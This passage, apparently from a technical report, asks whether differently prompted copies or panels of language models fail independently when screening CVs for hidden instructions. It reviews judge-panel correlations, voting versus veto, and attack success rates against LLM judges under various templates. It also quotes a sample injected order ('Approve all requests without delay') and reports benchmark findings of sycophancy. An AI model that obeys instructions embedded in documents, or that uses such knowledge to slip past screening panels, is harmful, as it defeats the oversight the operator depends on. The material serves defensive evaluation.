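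The skeptic was more useful on two of the harder datasets, where its correlation with the advocate fell to 0.29 and 0.38. It may have differed from the other personas more than the expert did because telling a model to doubt a claim partly tells it what to look for. The system lost some of this benefit by taking a majority vote before the skeptic could veto, which let the advocate and the expert decide the result. The personas also spoke in turn, so some of the correlation may come from later speakers following earlier ones. Measuring how much correlation the personas removed would require a comparison with three copies of the model under one prompt.

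Other evidence suggests that personas do change which questions a model gets right. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports large variation of this kind on multiple-choice questions, even in larger models and even when a persona's gender or age has no bearing on the subject. But a model also gets different questions right when it answers twice under the same persona. The variation between personas helps an ensemble only to the extent that it exceeds this random variation.

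Varied output can also mislead an operator into thinking that samples fail independently. In all seven models tested in *More Is Not More* (2026), personas widened the spread of opinions on questions with no right answers. Most of the increase came from giving the model an occupation. Five personas could offer five different opinions on a job applicant but all overlook the same hidden instruction.

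### Selecting the best of many attempts

The strongest argument for varied prompts comes from tasks in which one correct attempt is enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, study best-of-N selection, where a model makes N attempts and a reliable checker picks a correct one if any exists. Their theorem, which rests on two hypotheses, compares N attempts under one ordinary prompt with N attempts that each use a prompt drawn at random from a pool.

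The variation hypothesis is that, on every input that at least one prompt can solve, the logarithm of the failure probability θ varies between prompts, with an average distance from its mean of at least some fixed m. The fidelity hypothesis is that no prompt in the pool is much worse overall than the ordinary one. If the model used any single prompt from the pool for all N attempts, its failure rate over all inputs would be at most 1 + ε times that of the ordinary prompt, with ε below 1.

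Let F(N) be the share of inputs on which all N attempts fail, and F(∞) the share that would remain unsolved after any number of attempts. If both hypotheses hold, then

F_varied(N) ≤ [F_plain(N) − F_plain(∞)] / (1 + C) + F_varied(∞)

where C grows at least in proportion to m²N/(1 + ε), and F_varied(∞) is no larger than F_plain(∞). Varied prompts can thus solve some inputs that the ordinary prompt never would, and they reduce the other failures faster.

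Suppose, as an extreme example, that there are two equally common kinds of input. Prompt A fails 90% of the time on the first kind and 10% on the second, and prompt B does the reverse. Ten attempts under prompt A all fail on 17% of inputs, and nearly all of those inputs are of the first kind. If each attempt instead uses one of the two prompts at random, it fails half the time on either kind, and ten attempts all fail on only 0.1% of inputs.

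The theorem shows what follows if prompts separate a model's errors, but it can't show that they do, because its hypothesis of variation assumes it. The result also applies to a veto, but a prompt that objects to everything would then look excellent, even though it would block honest applicants. A checker of computer programs, by contrast, can reject wrong attempts without penalty.

Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of variation on about 400 basic Python problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 100 programs for each problem. Pass@100 is the share of problems for which at least one program passed every test. The last column gives the average similarity of the programs' text, where 1 means identical word use.

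| What varied in the prompt | Pass@100 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.821 | 0.215 |
| One of thirteen roles | 0.826 | 0.206 |
| One of ten strategy instructions | 0.899 | 0.163 |
| A line from the nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* | 0.816 | 0.217 |

The model solved about two more problems with the roles than with the plain prompt, and about 31 more with the instructions. A typical role told the model that it was a perfectionist, a mentor or a communicator, and described that character's temperament. The instructions were about the program itself. One asked for a functional style that never changes a variable, another for tests before code, and a third for speed and low memory use even if the code became more complex. A few, such as a request for long variable names and detailed comments, concerned only presentation. The score is for all ten instructions together, so it is unclear which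 of them helped.

A temperature higher than the 0.6 used in these tests could provide part of this gain more easily. The researchers tried five temperatures on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, and plain sampling generally improved as the temperature rose. The best result with strategy instructions was only 2.6% above the best result without them.

The researchers also had the model suggest several approaches to each question, then gave each attempt a different one. When GPT-4o mini used its own suggestions, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 100 attempts rose from 78.5% to 83.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 73% to 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The suggestions had to be relevant, since baking tips did not help and neither did repeating the question verbatim.

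Rephrasing the question did less than suggesting ideas in that comparison. But in a separate test with ten attempts per HumanEval problem, the best rephrasing method raised GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.5%. Rephrasing can change more than the style, because it can clarify a requirement that the original wording made hard to notice.

The benefit was smaller for stronger models. With self-generated ideas, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from 90.9% to 95.7% on HumanEval, but the 72-billion-parameter version stayed at 96.3%. The larger model had little room to improve, so the test cannot show whether varied prompts would help a strong model on harder problems.

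### When a vote loses the gain

Best-of-N selection needs the right answer to appear only once, but a majority vote needs it to appear more often than any other answer. Wang and colleagues state that, as the number of samples grows, best-of-N accuracy on a question tends to 100% if the right answer has any chance of appearing, while a vote's accuracy does so only if the right answer is the single most likely one.

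Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, and varied prompts change these figures to 25% and 45%. The chance of at least one right answer in 20 attempts rises from 88% to 99.7%, but a vote among many samples still picks the wrong answer. Varied prompts can also change the result of a vote from right to wrong, for example if they lower the right answer's share from 45% to 38% and raise the wrong answer's share from 40% to 42%. On the MATH problems, varied prompts did not consistently improve the results of voting.

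Nitarach got the same result in the mathematics competition. The four system prompts were meant to make the model's errors less correlated by leading it along different paths. Nitarach calls this idea intuitive but wrong, and found that the model's capability mattered far more.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples under the same prompt makes a vote more likely to pick that answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

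Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The two results are compatible because a question the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one it gets right 50% of the time can gain 50. Many small losses and a few large gains can add up to a slight improvement. An attacker, though, cares about the inputs on which the vote has made failure nearly certain.

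Agreement among the samples was a poor sign that their answer was correct. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than random guessing.

With enough samples spread evenly over several prompts, the answer with the highest average probability across those prompts wins the vote. Varied prompts therefore correct a wrong vote only if enough of them move the model away from its most common wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides evidence on how often ordinary differences in wording do this. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each question they were assigned. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong if at least 80% of a participant's samples gave the same answer and at most 30%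 were right.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of GPQA Diamond questions for every participant who tested the question. On average, only two or three participants tested each question, and they may have shared code, so the figure would probably be lower with many independently written prompts. Even so, people who ask the same question in their own words often get the same mistake.

Asking the model to reason step by step had a clearer effect. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it raised accuracy on GPQA by 6.7 percentage points, and the share of questions that every participant got confidently wrong fell from 11% to 8%. The most common answer changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as from right to wrong. The changes from right to wrong mean that the step-by-step prompt must have failed on some questions that the direct prompt got right, and an ensemble needs prompts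 that fail on different questions. But most of the effect was a general improvement, which an operator could get by using the step-by-step prompt for every copy.

### Different readings of the question

Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, varied the question rather than the persona. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each yes/no question. One model then answered all three, giving relevant facts before each answer, and the majority answer was taken as final. They compared this with a vote among three different models that all answered the same interpretation.

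Rosales and Miret compared each vote with its best single member. For OpenAI's models, the vote among interpretations scored 1.35 points below its best member on average, and the vote among models scored 3.73 points below. For Meta's Llama models, the vote among interpretations scored 11.12 points above its best member, and the vote among models scored 10.53 points below. They conclude that diverse interpretations work better than diverse models.

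This measure favours interpretations because a group of different models often contains one that is much stronger than the others and so hard to beat. The absolute scores for the OpenAI models are less favourable.

| Question set | Vote among interpretations, average of three models | Vote among interpretations, best model | Vote among three models | GPT-4 on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
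| BoolQ | 72.3% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| StrategyQA | 62.3% | 69.7% | 68.0% | 74.9% |
| PubMedQA | 86.7% | 99.8% | 92.8% | 68.5% |

An operator who knew which model to choose would do slightly better with interpretations on the first two sets, but would do best by giving GPT-4 the original question. Without that knowledge, the operator would do better by mixing models.

The large gain for the Llama models looks like an artefact. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 answered 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of questions correctly under the three interpretations, so at most 23.8% of questions had a correct answer among the three. But the vote scored 53.8%, which is impossible if it only chooses among those answers. Some of the score must come from how the software extracted answers or broke ties, and random guessing on yes/no questions is right about half the time.

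The experiment gives stronger evidence that interpretations change a model's answers than that voting over them helps. GPT-3.5 scored 86.5%, 67.9% and 48.3% on PubMedQA under the three interpretations. A persona leaves the question unchanged, but a new interpretation can turn it into one with a different answer. Rosales and Miret judged a third of a random sample from BoolQ to be ambiguous. On ambiguous questions, a model that settles on the wrong reading will probably fail however often it runs, and a prompt that imposes another reading can correct it. Reinterpreting a question can help much less if it has only one sensible reading.

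The same could apply to the CVs. "Approve all requests without delay" might describe a duty in the applicant's last job or be an order to the model. A prompt that makes one copy consider whether the line is an order changes the task in a way that a suspicious-clerk persona may not.

### Three general-purpose system prompts

Many operators start from a long system prompt that describes a helpful assistant and sets its tone. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of such a prompt affects two failures of assistants that remember facts about their users. In sycophancy, the assistant endorses a belief stored in its memory even though the question calls for an objective answer. In leakage, a stored fact influences the answer to an unrelated question. *PersistBench* ran 50 tests of each kind with system prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.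 A test counted as failed if any of its three runs failed.

| Model | Sycophancy (ChatGPT / Gemini / Claude prompt) | Leakage (ChatGPT / Gemini / Claude prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58% / 58% / 58% | 12% / 16% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% / 82% / 90% | 38% / 38% / 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 100% / 100% | 54% / 56% / 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% / 100% | 74% / 64% / 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% / 96% / 100% | 62% / 52% / 62% |

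No failure rate changed by more than 12 percentage points (six tests), and no prompt was consistently better. Rewording the user's questions also made little difference.

A model can fail at similar rates under different prompts without failing the same tests. GPT-5.2 failed 29 of the 50 sycophancy tests under each prompt, so any two prompts could share as few as 8 failures or as many as 29. Nearly complete overlap is certain only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, which failed all or nearly all of the sycophancy tests under every prompt.

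The benchmark does indicate how much correlation a second prompt would have to reduce. On the full set of 200 sycophancy tests, GPT-5.2 failed 36% in one run and 49% in at least one of two runs under the same prompt. If each run fails equally often, both runs failed on 23% of the tests, compared with 13% if the failures were independent, which gives a correlation (φ) of about 0.44.

Instructions about how to use the memories had a larger effect, at least on some models. One prompt told the assistant to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. It reduced failures in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but sycophancy remained high in Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Changing the prompt may help less on these tests than it usually would, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail.

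### Which prompt changes alter the computation

Every change to a prompt alters some of the model's internal activations, but it matters to an ensemble only if it also alters the chance of failure on particular inputs. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives one reason why personas may do less than their descriptions suggest. It identifies the direction in which each of eight reasoning personas shifts a model's activations. These directions overlap so much that they amount to between 1.9 and 3.7 independent ones, depending on the model.

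Bahuguna's measurements suggest that a prompt has to change the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favored the letter it gave over the next option by more than 700 million to one. The reasoning already written had settled the answer. A model computes each new token from all the text before it, so a prompt that changes the reasoning also changes what the answer is based on.

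The prompts that produced measurable differences mostly fit this account. They named a solution method, supplied an idea about the particular question, imposed a different reading of it, asked for written reasoning, or set rules for using a specific piece of information. Descriptions of a character's profession or temperament mostly either changed the style or lowered accuracy without adding disagreement. A skeptic is a partial exception because the role implies a different task. Rewording matters when it changes how the model interprets the question.

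Different methods can still produce the same error, as they did in the programs that used the wrong circle in three programming languages. An operator can check whether prompts lead to different errors by estimating θ under each one on the same labelled documents. Chance differences between repeated runs make mixing prompts look more useful than it is, so a fair test also compares two halves of one prompt's runs as if they came from different prompts.

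Of the company's five prompts for screening CVs, the three personas are the least likely to pass such a test, especially if each copy writes only "safe" or "unsafe". The checklist and the request to list every sentence that reads like a command are more promising, because both can make the model write something that the other copies do not.

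## Panels of different models on ordinary inputs

The company could send each CV to five different models instead of giving five copies of one model different prompts. The models would have different weights and at least partly different training data, which should make them more likely to fail on different documents. In the study of contest programs, changing the model reduced shared failures much more than changing the prompting strategy did. If models from rival companies still often fail together, an operator should not expect copies of one model with different prompts to fail more independently.

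### Nine judges from seven families

Many developers use panels of models to grade the output of other models. Kohli measured how independent the judges on one such panel were. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Every pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge failed if it disagreed with the most common human label.

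Each judge failed on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The mean correlation between their failures was the 0.39 cited earlier, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had failed independently, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and wrong on about 0.04. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

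On 22 of the 51 pairs, no label had the support of half the people, so it seems harsh to call a judge wrong there. On the other 29, at least half the people chose the same label. The mistakes were also lopsided, with the panel wrongly reporting a contradiction on 26 of the 51 pairs. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

### What difficulty explains

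Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts some overlap in errors, because more judges get hard pairs wrong than easy ones. Kohli built a null model to allow for this. Kohli first sorted the pairs into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, then counted how often each judge gave each label for each correct label within a group. A simulation drew every judge's vote independently from those frequencies, 10,000 times per pair, and took the majority each time.

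The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of this gap with three difficulty groups, and 13.5% with ten. Kohli also shuffled each judge's failures among pairs in the same group, which preserves the failure rates and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges. After the shuffle, the mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

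These tests show that human disagreement explains little of the overlap, but difficulty for models, which Eckhardt and Lee's θ would measure here, could still explain it. People can disagree equally about two pairs of sentences even if one pair contains a phrase that nearly every model misreads. A measure of difficulty for models would explain more of the overlap, but it would not make the panel more reliable, because the judges would still fail on the same pairs.

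For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 human labels for each pair, so only the pairs' difficulty could make their failures correlate. Ten human labels were worth about 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. The models' failures were much more concentrated on particular pairs than people's.

### Checks with other prompts and temperatures

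To see whether the result depended on the prompt, Kohli reran the nine judges on the same pairs under four other conditions. The panel was worth 2.17 votes with reworded instructions, 2.15 with the labels in reverse order, and 2.17 at a temperature of 0.5 instead of zero. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so the checks show that the models overlap about equally whichever of these prompts they share. They don't show what happens when panel members have different prompts, or how closely a judge's failures under one prompt match its failures under another. Kohli did not test personas but says they could in principle change the correlations.

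### Thirty-two newer judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a larger panel of mostly newer models from ten companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Like Kohli, they used 1,000 items from each of three collections. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, while in AlphaNLI the judge chooses which of two explanations better connects two events. The correlations given below for the 32 judges are calculated from the published numbers of effective votes.

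| Collection | Nine judges: correlation | Nine judges: effective votes | Nine judges: vote / best judge | 32 judges: correlation | 32 judges: effective votes | 32 judges: vote / best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% / 71.8% | 0.49 | 1.97 | 68.6% / 72.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% / 84.2% | 0.43 | 2.23 | 86.5% / 85.3% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% / 91.2% | 0.48 | 2.00 | 93.0% / 93.5% |

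The larger panel was worth slightly fewer votes on every collection because its members' failures were more correlated. Some of the extra correlation may arise because the panel includes up to five models from the same company. All 32 judges were wrong on 38 of the MNLI pairs, compared with 51 for Kohli's nine, and on 8 and 4 items in the other two collections. Li and colleagues point out that differences in item difficulty could produce this clustering of errors, so we can't tell from it why the models fail together.

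Li and colleagues also changed the prompt for one judge at a time, which is closer to prompt diversification. They reordered that judge's answer options and kept the other judges' answers the same. They then measured how closely the judges' disagreements with the human labels matched, and compared the result with that of a simulated judge that switched answers just as often but at random.

Switching answers at random would on average have made the judge less like the rest of the panel in all 91 combinations of judge and collection. The real switches made it more like the rest in 37, and in 86 they left more overlap than nearly all the random simulations did. When judges changed their answers on MNLI, they moved to whichever remaining label most people preferred 87% of the time. A new order therefore tended to move a judge towards another plausible answer, which other judges were also likely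 to give. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the order from ordinary variation between repeated runs, but either way, a judge that changes its answers does not necessarily become more independent.

### One model under three prompts

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) varied both the model and the prompt within one panel. They needed to check labels on 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four European languages. A judge had to decide whether a description supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, contradicted it, or left it open. The panel's 21 configurations paired each of seven models with each of three prompts: a plain instruction, a structured prompt with examples, and a role with systematic guidelines.

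The configurations form 210 pairs. Their failure correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Each family supplied only one model, so the configurations in each of the 21 within-family pairs differ only in their prompt. The 0.53 average therefore directly measures how much one model's failures overlap across prompts.

Single configurations failed on 12% of products on average. Two configurations that each failed at that rate would both fail on 7.0% of products at a correlation of 0.53 (two prompts), 5.0% at 0.34 (two models), and 1.4% if they were independent. By this estimate, adding a second prompt with a veto removes about 70% as many failures as adding a second model. A majority vote benefited less from prompts.

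| Panel | Votes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

With three votes, varying the prompt gained 1.9 points and varying the model gained 3.8. These are the most encouraging figures for prompt diversification so far, but they have some weaknesses.

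The reference labels depend partly on the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the data generator's label without human review when the 21-vote majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. An expert decided the remaining 1,416 cases. The full panel is therefore automatically counted as right on most products, and a smaller panel is counted as wrong whenever it disagrees with the full panel on those products. This favors large panels and probably mixed ones. An expert who audited 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, which suggests that the full panel's true accuracy is nearer 93%. That would be close to the 92.1% recorded for the best single configuration, although a full review would change that figure too.

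The correlation across families may also understate how similar the models are. The configurations' accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, which limits φ between the best and the worst to about 0.53.

The most important gap in the product-judge results is the lack of repeated runs of the same model under the same prompt. Such runs can differ by chance, and their correlation varied in earlier results. In PersistBench, two runs of GPT-5.2 under one prompt had a correlation of about 0.44 on the sycophancy tests. Chen measured 0.80 between repeated samples from one model on academic questions. If the product judges' repeated runs would also have correlated at 0.80, the new prompts lowered the correlation a good deal. A high baseline is likely because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.1, but the published figures can't confirm it.

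### Better models make more similar mistakes

The panels above contain at most a few dozen models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350, using answers from two public leaderboards and a test on CVs. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

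On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

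This measure is the share of questions both models get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer, so two models that rarely fail together could still score 100%. It matters most for a vote with several options, because identical wrong answers are harder to outvote than scattered ones. When the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong answers to the same question are always identical.

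Kim and colleagues also found that, on Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these similarities. On HELM, the fitted agreement rate rises from 60% for two models of average accuracy to about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

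The CV test is close to the company's own task. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But even with different models, applicants rejected by one employer were much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than they would have been if the rankings were independent.

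Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the trend differently. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, if each draws its answer from its own probabilities for the options. Chance agreement assumes that each model is right at its usual rate, independently of the other, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, then

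chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they agree 85% of the time, κ is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. With two options, equal accuracy and definite answers, κ equals φ. With more options, κ counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, but φ does not.

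Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ was higher among more accurate models on both sets of questions. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain part of it, since accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated financial market, without using an answer key. It measured how strongly the models' trading was correlated, leaving out the part that responded to an asset's mispricing. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, even after allowing for pairs from the same company.

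Because of this trend, upgrading a panel's members can make their remaining failures overlap more. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's value fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93. The panel may still become more accurate, since better judges fail less often.

### How often every member is wrong

Chen objects that this attention to pairs is misplaced. Operators use the average correlation between pairs to decide whether combining models is worthwhile, but the limit on a panel is β, the rate at which all its members are wrong together. Pairwise correlations cannot determine β for three or more members.

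Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails together, even when they are all zero. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of unsafe document and three copies screening them. In one panel, all three copies miss the first kind, and a different single copy misses each of the other kinds. In another panel, no copy misses the first kind, and a different pair of copies misses each of the others. In both panels, every copy misses half the documents, and any two copies both miss a quarter, as independence predicts. But all three copies miss a quarter of the documents in the first panel and none in the second.

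In practice, the error from relying on pairs seems to grow with the panel. On the mathematics problems, Chen's statistical model necessarily matched the true β for two models because it was fitted to pairs, but it underestimated β by more as the panel grew towards all 67. The size of the gap depends heavily on using the right kind of correlation. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put ordinary φ values into a formula meant for the correlation of hidden continuous scores, which made the true rate look 32 times the prediction instead of about 2.5 times.

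*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to pairs among 12 language models. It closely matched how often any given number of them failed together on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The two results are compatible because the smaller panel leaves less room for error, and Chen found almost no unanimous failures on multiple-choice questions either.

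Multiple-choice questions can hide shared ignorance because some models guess correctly. On 130 graduate-level science questions with four options, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. But if 52 models guessed at random on a question, at least one would almost certainly be right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were 10 that every tested model got wrong. A screening copy that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can also guess correctly. Under a veto, a lucky guess of "unsafe" would count as a caught attack, but the same guessing would also block harmless CVs.

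For a veto, β measured on unsafe documents is exactly the rate at which attacks get through, so an operator should count it directly. For a majority vote, β is only a lower limit on the error rate, which can be much higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. No selector could have done better than 98.4%, but the vote fell short of that because too many models shared a mistake on questions that others answered correctly.

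### The cases that a vote can change

A high correlation, or even a high β, doesn't make a panel useless. If all members are right or all are wrong, combining them changes nothing. A panel can improve on its best member only when that member is wrong and at least one other is right. Chen expresses the largest possible gain as

largest gain over the best member = P(best member wrong) − β

On the mathematics problems, the best model failed on 16.4% and all the models failed together on 5.2%, so a panel could improve on the best model by up to 11.2 percentage points. A panel's members may fail together on most of their inputs and still help on the few where the vote is decisive. Suppose two copies of a model each miss 10% of unsafe documents and both miss 8%. Their failure correlation is 0.78, but if either copy can veto a document, the pair still stops a fifth of the documents that one copy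 alone would miss.

In Kohli's tests, majority voting achieved little of the possible gain over the best single judge. On 659 MNLI pairs, some judges were right and others were wrong. The best judge was right on 428 of these and the majority on 430, so voting gained two pairs out of a possible 231. On SNLI, the majority was right on 65 fewer pairs than the best judge, because weaker judges outvoted the best one when it was right more often than they corrected it. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes barely helped.

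Votes do better when the members are about equally accurate. Chen compared three samples from the best model with one sample each from three different models of similar accuracy. Failures had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across the repeated samples, and the different models' combined answer was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. When Chen formed every group of three from 15 models of mixed ability, the vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on an easier set. Using several prompts with one model may have an advantage here, if no prompt makes the model much worse.

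Choosing members that complement one another also helps. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges ranked 15th or lower. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement made the panel more accurate and its members less alike, typically by removing strong judges that duplicated each other. Under the rule that put diversity first, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and some of that gain is luck because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. An operator could choose prompts the same way, keeping a mediocre prompt if it catches documents that the better ones miss, and then check the choice on new documents.

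Disagreement within a panel can also show a person which cases to review. In the product panel, the majority had less than 70% of the votes on about 11% of products, and those products contained about half of the panel's recorded errors. When the expert checked 100 unanimous labels, none needed changing. A split vote on a CV could therefore be a good reason to have someone read it, provided it came from an ordinary applicant. If an attacker finds a text that every copy passes, there will be no split vote to prompt a review.

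## Attacks on differently prompted copies of a model and on committees of judges

The tests described so far did not use inputs written to deceive a model. Most experiments with hostile inputs test one prompt at a time, reuse an attack on a different request or model, or attack a committee of different models. The company can learn something about its five copies from each kind of experiment, but none is quite the test it needs.

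### One judge under three templates

Language models now grade essays, code and the output of other models, and anyone whose work they grade has a reason to deceive them. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge model's resistance to attack depends on its prompt. The judge compared a reference translation with a deliberately poor one that contained an attack. It saw each pair in both orders, and the attack counted as successful whenever the judge did not choose the reference. The researchers used fixed attack texts and did not tailor them to any judge.

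The safest prompt template for one model can be the most dangerous for another. One attack succeeded against Mistral-7B in 37.5% of trials under a plain template and in 96.3% under a longer one called Arena-Hard. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack never succeeded under Arena-Hard but succeeded in 73.3% of trials under a template from Google.

As with the system prompts in PersistBench, the rates alone don't show which inputs caused the failures, so we can't conclude from them that the templates have different weak points. Suppose a tester tries ten attack texts on two prompts. The table shows three possible results.

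| Texts that defeat prompt A | Texts that defeat prompt B | Success rates (A / B) | Texts that defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 | 30% / 60% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 9 | 30% / 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 30% / 30% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same success rates, but letting prompt B veto what prompt A accepts stops no additional attacks in the first row and every attack in the second. In the third row, the two prompts have equal rates and share no failures.

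Success rates set limits on the overlap between failures. Mistral-7B's largest change in success rate was between the plain template, which failed in 37.5% of trials, and Arena-Hard, which failed in 96.3%. Both must have failed in at least 33.8% of trials, so at least nine in ten of the trials that defeated the model under the plain template also defeated it under Arena-Hard.

Comparing several attacks is more informative. For any one attack, the rate at which two templates both fail cannot exceed the failure rate of the better one. Littlewood and Strigini used this limit for intrusion detectors, and the table applies it to two of the judges.

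| Judge and template | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain | 37.5% | 40.8% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 1.7% | 87.1% |
| Upper limit on both failing | 37.5% | 1.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 5.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 39.2% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Upper limit on both failing | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.3% |

Prompt diversification helps for Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker who picks the best of the three attacks succeeds 15.8% of the time against the plain template and 39.2% against Arena-Hard, but at most 6.3% of the time when both templates must accept the poor translation. For Mistral-7B, the upper bound on success against both templates is 42.5%, no better than with the plain template alone. The second template stops one attack, but the attacker can use another.

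The Arena-Hard template includes an instruction, missing from the plain template, for the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. This probably explains some of the difference, since the prompts that changed results on ordinary questions were mostly the ones that made the model write something different.

These rates include ordinary mistakes as well as successful attacks. A judge that always picked the first translation would score 50%, and Mistral-7B scored 49.2% and 50.4% on two of the attacks under Google's template, so some of the apparent attack success may be a preference for one position.

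The researchers also searched for a better template by swapping its parts one at a time, using one attack, one language pair and the judge OpenChat-3.5. The resulting template cut the first attack's success against Mistral-7B from 96.3% to 14.2%. On OpenChat-3.5 itself, the same attack succeeded 14.2% of the time with the new template and 3.3% with Arena-Hard, although the researchers describe the new template as consistently better than the existing ones.

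### A safety prompt switched on and off

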